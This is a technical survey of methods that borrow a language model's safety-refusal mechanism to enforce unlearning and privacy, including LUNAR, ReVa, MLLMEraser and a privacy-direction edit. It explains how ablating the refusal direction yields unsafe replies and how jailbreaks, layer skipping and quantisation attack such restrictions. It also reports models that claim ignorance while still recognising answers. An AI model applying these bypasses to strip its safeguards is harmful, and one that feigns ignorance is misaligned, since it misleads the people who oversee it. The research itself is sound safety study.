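# Using a language model's refusal mechanism to enforce forgetting, privacy and copyright

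## Refusal, unlearning and the idea of using one for the other

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this is called safety refusal. Since 2024, researchers have found internal representations that control this behaviour, and some have used them for other purposes, such as making a model decline questions about facts it should forget or personal data it should not reveal. A refusal-based restriction is any limit on forgotten facts, personal data or copyrighted text that works by making the model decline.

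In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Llama2-7B on a set of invented contracts and then applied a method for making it forget some of that material. They asked it for the effective date of a contract between two fictitious companies, Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA, which was 06-02-1998. The treated model replied, "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract", and named both companies. A comparison model that had never seen the contract gave a wrong date, 05-09-2002. The treated model declined because the method shifts its internal state, for questions about the contract, toward the state in which it already declines other prompts. Those other prompts can be questions about imaginary things or harmful requests, even though the contract itself is harmless. Shen and colleagues found that harmful requests work better when the model learned the facts in later training,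 as it did here.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation.

In a transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, a layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it, twice. A component called attention adds information from the tokens up to that point, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, adds the result of a computation on the one token's vector. For the token at position *i* and layer *l*:

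$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Every layer reads from this stream and writes to it, so a vector a researcher adds at one layer remains available to later layers.

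We can also picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that a point further along a direction represents more of the corresponding concept.

### One direction that turns refusal on and off

Most of the later work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), which examined 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. A preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), describes the hypothesis as a bottleneck in which many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, and that feature puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the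 model refuse harmless requests.

To find the feature, the team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. With *H* for the harmful prompts and *B* for the harmless ones, the difference in means is

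$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

This produces one candidate vector for each pair of layer and token position. The team kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else. That vector gives the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the model's activations induces refusal, and removing it reduces refusal.

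Adding a chosen vector to activations is called steering. Arditi and colleagues steered at the layer from which the vector came, at every token:

$$x' = x + r$$

Later studies often multiply the vector by a number that sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction. It uses the vector scaled to length one, written $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

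The team applied ablation at every layer and every token, so that no later component could write the direction back in.

Both predictions held. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablation lowered the refusal rates and produced unsafe replies. Steering produced refusals on a set of 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally answer. When asked to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, the steered Gemma 7B declined, with the explanation that "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

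Ablating the refusal direction did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the largest model of each family, making the ablation permanent changed scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. If further restrictions relied on the same direction, removing it would stop the refusals but leave the model's knowledge largely intact.

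The direction does not account for all refusals. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the permanent change made Llama-2 7B comply with 79.9% when the model ran without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but with only 22.6% when the prompt was in place. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without its system prompt and 79.2% with it. Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain this difference between the models by the wording of the prompts.

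Ablation requires access to a model's internals. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, so it needs no such access, but it may act on the same refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised string of characters to 128 harmful requests and found that activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one string and one small model.

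It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. This matters for borrowed refusals because a model that declined to discuss a contract on the grounds that contracts are dangerous would be of little use. The yoga reply shows that steering can produce this kind of answer. One way to reduce the ambiguity is to group prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by their content. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the average activation for answered prompts from the average for refused prompts. The difference in means remains in use, although Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, have since found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

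### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 5) and harmless ones (2, 1). The difference in means is *r* = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8).

A request's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 3 + 4 = 7 and the harmless average 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. We assume that this toy model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5.

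A harmless request at (1, 3) has a score of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, so the model answers it. Steering adds (3, 4), which moves the request to (4, 7) and raises its score to 2.4 + 5.6 = 8, so the model refuses.

A harmful request might lie at (4, 7). Ablation subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6), where the score is zero and the model complies. For the harmless request at (1, 3), ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves the same point, because the two requests differed only along the refusal direction.

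Ablation therefore differs from reversing the steering. Subtracting *r* from (4, 7) would return the request to (1, 3), with its old score of 3, while ablation sets the score to zero whatever it was before. If a model refused a question about a forgotten contract because of a shift along this same line, ablation would remove that shift together with the model's response to harmful requests. Only measurement can show whether the shifts in real models lie along the same line.

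### Unlearning, erasure and suppression

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One reason to do this is European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though how far that right applies to trained models is still debated. Another is copyright, since authors and publishers have sued AI companies over the use of their work. Safety researchers also want to remove dangerous knowledge from models before release. Each case involves a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

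The ideal result is the model that would have existed without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* everything in *D* except *F*. Training involves chance, so it defines a probability distribution over possible models, written $\mathcal{L}$. If $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ a model trained from scratch on *R*, unlearning is exact when

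$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

and approximate when some chosen measure of distance between the two distributions stays below a set tolerance. Researchers may measure that distance in the models' parameters or in their behaviour, but the comparison is always with retraining.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request is usually too expensive, which is why other methods exist. Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing the unwanted content. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) note that a model retrained without any pictures of Spiderman could still generate something that resembles him, because models generalise from the remaining data. They distinguish two goals that are often both called "unlearning". Erasure removes knowledge from the model's weights, the numbers set by training,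 while suppression leaves the knowledge in place and stops the model from expressing it. Most methods for generative models use suppression, which Cooper and colleagues argue cannot replace erasure where a law requires removal.

The difference also determines which attackers a restriction can withstand. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), suppression holds against people who can only send a model ordinary prompts. True forgetting would hold even against someone with full access to the weights, but it remains an open problem for large models.

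Refusal is a form of suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify LUNAR as what they call behavioural refusal, which they consider a way of adjusting a model to a policy, not unlearning. The contract example illustrates their point. The model that never saw the contract guessed a date, so a model that consistently declines is easy to tell apart from it, and by the retraining standard a wrong date is better than a refusal.

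Many users would reasonably prefer a refusal to an invented answer. Someone who needs the date of a contract, for example, is better served by "I cannot determine" than by a made-up date. Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding an answer is often enough when the only concern is exposing the data. They object when the aim is to remove the data's influence, or when the restriction has to survive further training or attack.

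The main reason to unlearn dangerous knowledge is to have a protection that survives attack. Jailbreaks can defeat refusal training, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an unlearned model is safer because it lacks the dangerous knowledge even when a jailbreak succeeds. This argument holds only if the knowledge has been erased. If the "unlearned" model merely refuses, it may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Erasure also has limits, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that it kept, and that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures.

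### Four test sets

Most of the experiments on refusal-based forgetting use one or more of the following.

- TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.
- PISTOL, the source of the contract above, consists of invented sales and employment contracts. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, gave the parties random strings of letters as names and kept the answers short and exact.
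- WMDP, by Li and colleagues, is a set of four-choice questions, 4,157 in its first version, that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.
- MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Researchers use it to check for collateral damage, as in *ICCU* (2026), a recent method that also relies on refusal.

Scores on these tests need careful interpretation because many studies count forgetting as a drop in ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer. A model that always refuses scores close to zero, whatever its weights contain, while a model that never saw the data will often score higher because its guesses share some words with the correct answer. The original version of TOFU avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that the treated model assigns to right and wrong answers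 with those of a model trained only on the retain set. Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies use the TOFU questions without that comparison, and that WMDP has no retrained model to compare with.

Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, one of which trained a model to reply with variants of "I do not know the answer". They were early in asking how anyone could tell whether the information is really gone when a model abstains. None of the four methods unlearned effectively on their measure.

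### Why borrow refusal, and what the evidence has to show

Despite these reservations, borrowing refusal has practical advantages, because safety training has already taught the model to decline politely and in context. Models treated with other methods often do this less well. When Shen and colleagues asked such models the same contract question, some gave a false date, one still gave the true date, and one replied, "I'm not sure what you're asking."

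The method is also attractive because it takes little compute. The vector is again a difference in mean activations, this time between prompts the model already declines and the forget set. *TULIP* (2026) restates this compactly. Training then changes only one weight matrix, usually in a single layer, so that activations for questions about the forget set move by that vector while activations for the retain set stay the same.

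Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach relies on the model's ability to refuse. If safety, forgetting and privacy all rely on it, damage to that ability could disable all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Whether this danger is real depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Do different refusals share internal features? A model might decline a harmful request and a question about a forgotten contract in similar words while using quite different features to do so.
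2. Do bypasses carry over? Shared features make this plausible but do not establish it. The direct test is to defeat one kind of refusal and measure what happens to the others.
3. Do failures coincide? Two protections that each fail on one prompt in ten will fail together on one in a hundred if they are independent, but on one in ten if the same prompts defeat both. Separate failure rates cannot distinguish these cases, so an experiment has to test both protections under the same attack.

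## Experiments that make a model refuse what it should forget or keep private

Several research groups have built refusal-based restrictions, using different sources for the refusal. LUNAR can use either a model's response to harmful requests or its response when it lacks the information to answer. ReVa, a later method, uses only the lack-of-information response, and MLLMEraser uses only the response to harmful requests. A fourth method, which protects personal data, starts from sentences that contain such data and needs no refused prompts. The choice of source affects how likely a restriction is to share features with safety refusal.

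### How LUNAR moves a question toward refusal

Researchers usually compute steering vectors from opposites, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Shen and colleagues conjectured that the two groups need not be opposites. If so, a vector could shift the activations for questions about a contract into the region where the model refuses, even though contracts have no natural opposite.

LUNAR starts with two collections of prompts. One is the forget set *F*, and the other is a set of reference prompts *Q* that the model already declines. Shen and colleagues run both through the model, average the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract:

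$$r = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} a_0(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} a_0(x)$$

Here $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activation for prompt *x*, and *r* is what they call the unlearning vector. Adding *r* to the activations while the model runs would be ordinary steering. LUNAR instead retrains part of the model so that it produces the shifted activations by itself. If $a(x)$ is the activation after retraining, the loss for a prompt is

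$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} \lVert a(x) - (a_0(x) + r) \rVert_2 & \text{if } x \in F \\ \lVert a(x) - a_0(x) \rVert_2 & \text{if } x \in R \end{cases}$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over both sets, which shifts questions in the forget set by *r* at every token and leaves questions in the retain set *R* where they were.

LUNAR retrains only the MLP's down-projection matrix, usually in a single layer, and freezes everything else. The MLP in each layer first expands a token's vector and applies a nonlinear function. The down-projection then shrinks the result, and the layer adds this output to the residual stream. Shen and colleagues chose this matrix because earlier interpretability research treats MLPs as a kind of memory, with the stored values in the down-projection. The activations in the formulas above are therefore the outputs of the MLP. In the conference version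 of the paper, *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report that retraining only this matrix makes the method 20 times more efficient.

No nonlinear function follows the down-projection, so finding the best new matrix is a linear regression. Let each row of *X* be the vector that enters the matrix for one token, and each row of *Y* the output wanted for that token. The solution is

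$$\hat{W} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where *λ* is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Computing the inverse is expensive for a large matrix, so in practice Shen and colleagues train by gradient descent. The formula still matters to them because it shows that the training has a definite optimum to converge to.

It also reveals what sort of edit LUNAR makes. For a token in the forget set, the wanted output is the old output plus *r*, and for a token in the retain set it is just the old output. If $W_0$ is the original matrix and $1_F$ is a column with a 1 for each forget-set token and a 0 for each retain-set token, then $Y = XW_0 + 1_F r^\top$. Putting this into the solution with *λ* = 0 gives

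$$\hat{W} = W_0 + u\,r^\top, \qquad u = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top 1_F$$

For an incoming vector *h*, the new matrix produces the old output plus $(h \cdot u)\,r$, where *r* is the unlearning vector. The vector *u* works as a detector, since $h \cdot u$ is close to 1 for tokens from the forget set and close to 0 for others. The new matrix still contains the old one and the other layers are unchanged, so this is suppression by construction in the previous section's terms, at least in the ideal solution.

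Such an edit can only be as selective as its detector. Shen and colleagues edited Llama2-7B at layer 19 and compared activations before and after the edit, at that layer and in the layers above. For the forget set, the average distance grew from 0.010 at layer 19 to 0.052 at the last layer. For the retain set, it grew from 0.000 to only 0.001. The detector therefore separated the two sets well, although they contained similar-looking questions.

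### Harmful requests or questions about imaginary things

The reference prompts determine which kind of refusal LUNAR uses. Shen and colleagues tried two sets of prompts. One was the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues had used, on subjects such as fraud, harassment and disinformation, which a model declines because of its safety training. For the other, they used GPT-4 to write 200 questions about invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport or the lifespan of a mythical creature. The model replies that it does not know the answers.

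With harmful requests as the reference, the unlearning vector is closely related to the refusal direction. Write $\bar{h}$, $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{f}$ for the average activations of harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts and the forget set. Then

$$r = \bar{h} - \bar{f} = (\bar{h} - \bar{b}) + (\bar{b} - \bar{f})$$

The first bracket is the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues used to obtain the refusal direction. The second is whatever distinguishes the forget set from other harmless text. In practice, the first bracket doesn't exactly match their difference, because they averaged the residual stream at the tokens just before the reply, while LUNAR uses MLP outputs.

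In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the harmful average was (5, 5), the harmless average was (2, 1) and the refusal direction was (3, 4). If the forget set averages (2, 3), the unlearning vector is (3, 2). Ablating the refusal direction would remove most of this vector, leaving (0.96, −0.72) and reducing its length from 3.6 to 1.2. A forget set further from other harmless prompts would give a vector with less of the refusal direction in it. How much of that direction real unlearning vectors contain has to be measured.

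Shen and colleagues removed individual facts that five models had learned in their original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful and imaginary reference prompts worked equally well. Overlap with the correct answer, measured by ROUGE, fell to 0.000 in every model with either set of prompts. Overlap on the retain set ranged from 0.859 to 0.996, and the choice of prompts changed it by at most 0.009 within any one model. Harmful prompts made the replies slightly more like a well-phrased refusal in three models, and imaginary prompts did so in the other two.

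For such facts, a developer who worried about tying forgetting to safety refusal could use questions about imaginary things without measurably worse results. For facts learned in later training, harmful requests worked better. Shen and colleagues cite other research showing that later training often weakens a model's ability to admit ignorance. Equal scores also don't establish whether the two vectors point the same way inside the model.

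Shen and colleagues choose LUNAR's layer to keep the model from giving irrelevant reasons for refusing, such as calling a contract dangerous. At each candidate layer, they generate replies and convert them into sentence embeddings, vectors that place sentences with similar meanings close together. They then compute the similarity $s_1$ between a reply and a wanted answer, such as an apology for not having access to the information, and the similarity $s_2$ between the reply and unrelated reasons such as harm, danger or unethical conduct. They pick the layer with the highest $s_1 - s_2$, which was layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and a layer between 16 and 21 in the other four models.

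The procedure filters replies by their wording, so a model edited with harmful reference prompts can produce an answer that sounds like ignorance. A reply such as "I cannot determine the effective date" does not show which kind of refusal produced it.

### What LUNAR's scores measure

Shen and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in one number, the deviation score. It is the distance from an ideal in which answers about the forget set have no words in common with the truth and answers about the retain set have all of them:

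$$DS = 100 \times \sqrt{\mathrm{ROUGE}_{F}^2 + (1 - \mathrm{ROUGE}_{R})^2}$$

Lower is better. On the PISTOL contracts, Llama2-7B gave the following results.

| Treatment | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 7.8 |
| DPO | 0.200 | 0.890 | 22.8 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 0.341 | 1.000 | 34.1 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) here means training the model to prefer variants of "I don't know" to the true answer. LUNAR also had the lowest score on Gemma-7B (6.3) and Qwen2-7B (5.9).

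The last row of the table shows how strongly ROUGE favours refusal. The retrained model kept everything it should have and lost points only for its guesses, yet its score is more than four times as bad as LUNAR's. LUNAR's 7.8 is therefore good evidence that the model reliably withholds the answers, but little evidence about whether they are gone from the model.

LUNAR's lead is smaller on TOFU, the dataset about fictitious authors. It scored 14.9 with Llama2-7B, against 15.2 for DPO. Answers in TOFU are longer, and a refusal that repeats words from the question will overlap with them by chance. On five tests of science and everyday reasoning, LUNAR changed Llama2-7B's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

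### LUNAR's own robustness tests

Shen and colleagues ran four attacks on the edited models and measured how much of the contract data came back. Two require access to the model's internals. One skips the edited layers, and the other subtracts the unlearning vector from the activations after the edit. The third is quantisation, a common way to save memory, which here stores each weight in only four bits. It has brought forgotten knowledge back in models treated with some other unlearning methods, because those methods change many weights by tiny amounts that the rounding undoes. The fourth rewords the questions. To defend against layer skipping, the researchers edited several layers instead of one. The numbers below are ROUGE overlap with the true answers.

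| Attack | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| Edited layers skipped | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Vector subtracted | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Questions reworded | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

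None of the attacks scored above 0.183, while models that had never seen the contracts scored between 0.261 and 0.383 by guessing. By this measure, the attacks recovered nothing useful.

The results for skipped layers are hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues print the attacked Llama2-7B's replies to 20 questions about one contract, and none is a refusal. The model gave a wrong date, named the goods as "x", and put the interest rate for late payment at "22222222%". Its only correct answer was to a question with two options. Skipping the layers evidently disabled refusal, but the garbled replies suggest that it also damaged the model in general. If so, the wrong answers are weak evidence that the knowledge was inaccessible.

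According to the closed-form solution, subtracting the vector *r* would fully reverse a perfectly trained edit, because each forget-set activation would equal its original value plus *r*. Shen and colleagues say this attack fails because training is imperfect and leaves each activation slightly off target. After subtraction, that small error is enough to spoil a precise fact, but it doesn't prevent the edited model from refusing, because the region that produces refusals is broad. This explanation is plausible, but it means the protection depends on training noise. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning*, an outside test, later recovered much of the contract data from a Llama2-7B model treated with LUNAR.

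The paper's appendices report two more tests. The first read the activations of intermediate layers as if they were the model's final output, and found no trace of the answers. The second measured how easily the forgotten text could be extracted. On the contracts, LUNAR scored 0.25 and five other methods scored between 0.52 and 0.77 (lower is better).

Shen and colleagues do not report two tests that matter for the danger of a common-cause failure, either in the main text or in the appendices. The first is to ablate the general refusal direction and then ask about the forgotten contracts. An attacker could compute this direction from public lists of harmful and harmless prompts without knowing anything about the forget set, which makes this test different from subtracting the unlearning vector. The second is to check whether the edited models still refuse harmful requests. The retain set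 held only harmless questions, so nothing in the loss preserves the model's response to harmful ones.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A more direct approach leaves the model's internals alone and trains on the words. For each question in the forget set, the developer picks a reply at random from a list of phrases such as "I don't know" and trains the model to produce it. If *π(y | x)* is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to question *x*, the loss is

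$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F,\; y \in \mathrm{IDK}}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

This was one of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested in the original TOFU study.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested a newer version called IDK+AP on the biology questions of WMDP, the proxy for dangerous knowledge. They asked each question in open form, to see whether the model would decline, and as multiple choice, to see whether it could still pick out the right answer. In Llama-3-8B, the training raised the refusal rate on open questions from 5.9% to 15.0%, but multiple-choice accuracy barely fell, from 71.1% to 70.7% (guessing would give 25%). In Zephyr-7B, another open chat model, refusals were much more frequent and accuracy again stayed high, so the model had learned to withhold answers it could still recognise.

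This is the clearest experimental case of refusal without forgetting, and it needed no attack. Changing the format of the question was enough.

Gu and colleagues generated questions about biological weapons from biomedical texts and paired them with ten stock refusals, including "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." This is worded as a safety refusal and doesn't claim ignorance. The method, which the literature classifies as "I don't know" training, may therefore have taught the model something close to a safety refusal in this experiment.

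### ReVa and the second question

Gu and colleagues wanted a model that forgets dangerous knowledge and then admits, consistently, that it lacks it. Their method, ReVa, therefore begins with a model that has already been through a different unlearning method, RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. RMU trains the model so that its activations for the forget set move toward a random vector *u*, scaled by a constant *c*. ReVa adds a second round of training in which a refusal vector *r* takes the place of the random one:

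$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ReVa}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)} \sum_{t \in x} \lVert a(t) - c\,r \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where *L(x)* is the number of tokens in *x* and *a(t)* the activation for token *t*. A separate term holds the activations for general text in place. As in LUNAR, only down-projection weights change.

ReVa's vector comes from 20 questions that nobody could answer. One asks for the number of neurons in the brain of a John Smith born in Springfield, Illinois, on a given day in 1990. A system prompt tells the model to admit when it does not know. Gu and colleagues record the activations at the last token before the reply and average them over the 20 questions. Unlike the earlier vectors, this one is an average with nothing subtracted, so it contains everything the 20 prompts have in common, including traces of the system prompt. None of the prompts is harmful, so ReVa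 uses the model's admission of ignorance rather than its refusal of harmful requests.

ReVa also differs from LUNAR in the form of its target, pulling all activations for the forget set toward a single point. LUNAR shifts every activation by the same amount, so two questions with different activations before the edit still have different activations after it, and the model can name the two companies while declining to give the date.

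A model might refuse a question once but answer when the user asks again, so Gu and colleagues measured refusal over two rounds. After each refusal they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to reply only yes or no. They counted the refusal as maintained if the model said "yes" or refused again. The two-round refusal rate is the share of questions the model refused at first multiplied by the share of those refusals it maintained. The results for Zephyr-7B on the biology questions follow.

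| Treatment | Refused at first | Refused in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

"I don't know" training and ReVa produced about the same number of initial refusals, but ReVa's refusals persisted far more often. Gu and colleagues conclude that training on words creates a shallow refusal, while training on activations creates a deeper one.

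The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A model that has learned to reply that it "cannot provide information" on weapons has not claimed ignorance, so it can reasonably answer "no" when asked whether it is sure that it doesn't know. The scoring would record that answer as a collapse, and would rate a model as firm if it simply had a habit of answering yes. ReVa's refusal rate also fell when Gu and colleagues kept asking in different words, from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

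ReVa had almost no effect without RMU first. Even in the best layer, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.7%, the same as in the untreated model, and the model refused only 2.4% of open questions. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that a model has to lose the knowledge before it can honestly refuse. This cannot be a general rule, because LUNAR produces refusals in models that still have the knowledge. A likelier explanation is that LUNAR trains on the kind of questions it will later face, whereas ReVa trains on passages of biomedical text and has to carry the refusal over to questions.

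Refusal did not carry over well between formats either. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. The model treated with RMU and ReVa, which declined about 61% of open questions, chose that option less than 10% of the time. Some other unlearning methods appeared to do much better, but a test of one of them, NPO, showed that the model was avoiding the first four options rather than indicating that it didn't know the answer. After NPO, Llama-3-8B chose the fifth option for 71.0% of the questions, and it did so just as often (71.1%) when Gu and colleagues replaced that option's text with an irrelevant remark about liking the weather in California.

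ReVa and LUNAR both suggest that models contain a usable representation of not knowing, drawn from a source other than harmful content. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether its mechanism is also separate from that of safety refusal. Gu and colleagues identify refusals by searching for phrases, and their list includes "sorry" and "unable to answer" as well as "I don't know". The refusal rate would therefore look the same if ReVa had triggered safety refusal on these questions, which concern biological weapons.

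### Steering only the questions that need it

LUNAR and ReVa both change the model's weights. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed and adds a vector to the activations each time the model runs. The models tested accept images as well as text, and the forget set consisted of fictitious people, each with a portrait and a written profile.

MLLMEraser uses safety refusal more directly than any of the other methods. Ding and colleagues averaged the model's activations for harmful requests it refused and subtracted the average for harmful requests it answered. They got the model to answer by using jailbreaks and altered images. Because the requests in both groups are harmful, the subtraction should cancel out the harmful content and leave what distinguishes refusing from answering. It may also pick up traces of the jailbreaks, which occur in only one group. This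 step doesn't involve the fictitious people, so the same vector could be used for any forget set.

Adding this vector to every input would ruin the model, as Ding and colleagues confirmed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on profiles that the model should have kept fell from 66.2% to 13.3%, and on real celebrities from 78.3% to 4.1%. Their solution is to make the shift depend on the input. If *h* is the activation at the last token of the prompt, the steered activation is

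$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\, W P h$$

The matrix *P* removes every component found in the activations of the retain set, so *Ph* is zero for those prompts and they receive no shift. Ding and colleagues then fit *W* by regression so that *WPh* is close to the refusal vector *d* for every prompt in the forget set.

The target is always the same vector *d*, so the fitted *W* has the form $d\,w^\top$ for some vector *w*, and the shift equals $(w \cdot Ph)\,d$. LUNAR's closed-form solution has the same structure, a detector multiplied by a refusal vector. The two methods differ in where the refusal vector comes from and in whether the edit is made to the weights or applied alongside them.

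With selective steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 19.2% on the forgotten people and only from 66.2% to 65.9% on the retained profiles. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 11.2% on the forgotten people and from 45.2% to 43.5% on the retained profiles. Steering was less effective when the questions were reworded and the images transformed, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy falling from 68.8% to 38.4%. The refusal vector is the same in both cases, so the detector, which was fitted to the original prompts and portraits, probably missed many of the altered ones.

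A restriction built this way can therefore fail in two places. The detector may miss an input, which would expose the forgotten profiles but leave safety refusal intact. Or something may neutralise the refusal vector, which could weaken safety refusal as well.

### Refusing to read out personal data

Privacy often poses a different problem, because the personal data may never have been in the model. A user can show a model a photograph of an identity card or a scanned form and ask for the address on it. Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Cerberus*, tried to make models decline such requests. They worked with LLaVA-NeXT, which converts images into inputs for a language model, and edited only the language model.

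They began with text. They presented sentences with and without personal data to the model, and introduced each one with a line that told it to examine a statement containing either sensitive or no private information. They recorded the internal states, paired sentences from the two groups at random, and computed the difference $\Delta$ for each pair. The direction for a layer is the unit vector along which these differences are largest overall:

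$$v = \underset{\lVert v \rVert = 1}{\mathrm{argmax}} \; \sum (v^\top \Delta)^2$$

Zhang and colleagues computed the direction using principal component analysis, which gives a result close to the difference in means when most pairs differ in the same way. They then used the direction on held-out sentences and correctly identified which member of a pair contained personal data more than 95% of the time, most reliably in the later layers.

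They then changed the weights of several of those layers, for example layers 15 to 25 in Vicuna-7B, by adding a multiple of the direction:

$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = W + c \cdot v$$

The printed formula adds a vector to a matrix, so the exact form of the edit is unclear. The procedure uses no training and no retain set. Whether the model still answers harmless requests depends on the coefficient *c*, and the usable range is narrow. In the Mistral-7B version, refusals of both private and harmless requests changed sharply over a small range of *c*, with a workable gap between the two at about 0.4 to 0.6.

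Zhang and colleagues tested the edited models on synthetic tables of personal details, portraits with invented contact information, and real scanned documents. Before the edit, the models refused less than 2% of requests about the tables and portraits. After the edit, the refusal rates were as follows:

| Language model | Tables | Portraits with details | Documents with personal data | Documents without | General image questions |
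|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.9% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 89.2% | 92.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The paper's main result, 93.3%, is the average of the first two columns. The last two columns show false positive rates, which were higher for documents than for general images in all three models. This makes sense because an agenda or a report looks more like a private document than most pictures do.

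A simple alternative is to put a privacy reminder in the prompt. With this reminder, the Mistral-7B version gave refusals for 65.2% of the tables and 50.6% of the portraits. A reminder in the system prompt made both Vicuna models refuse everything, including harmless questions.

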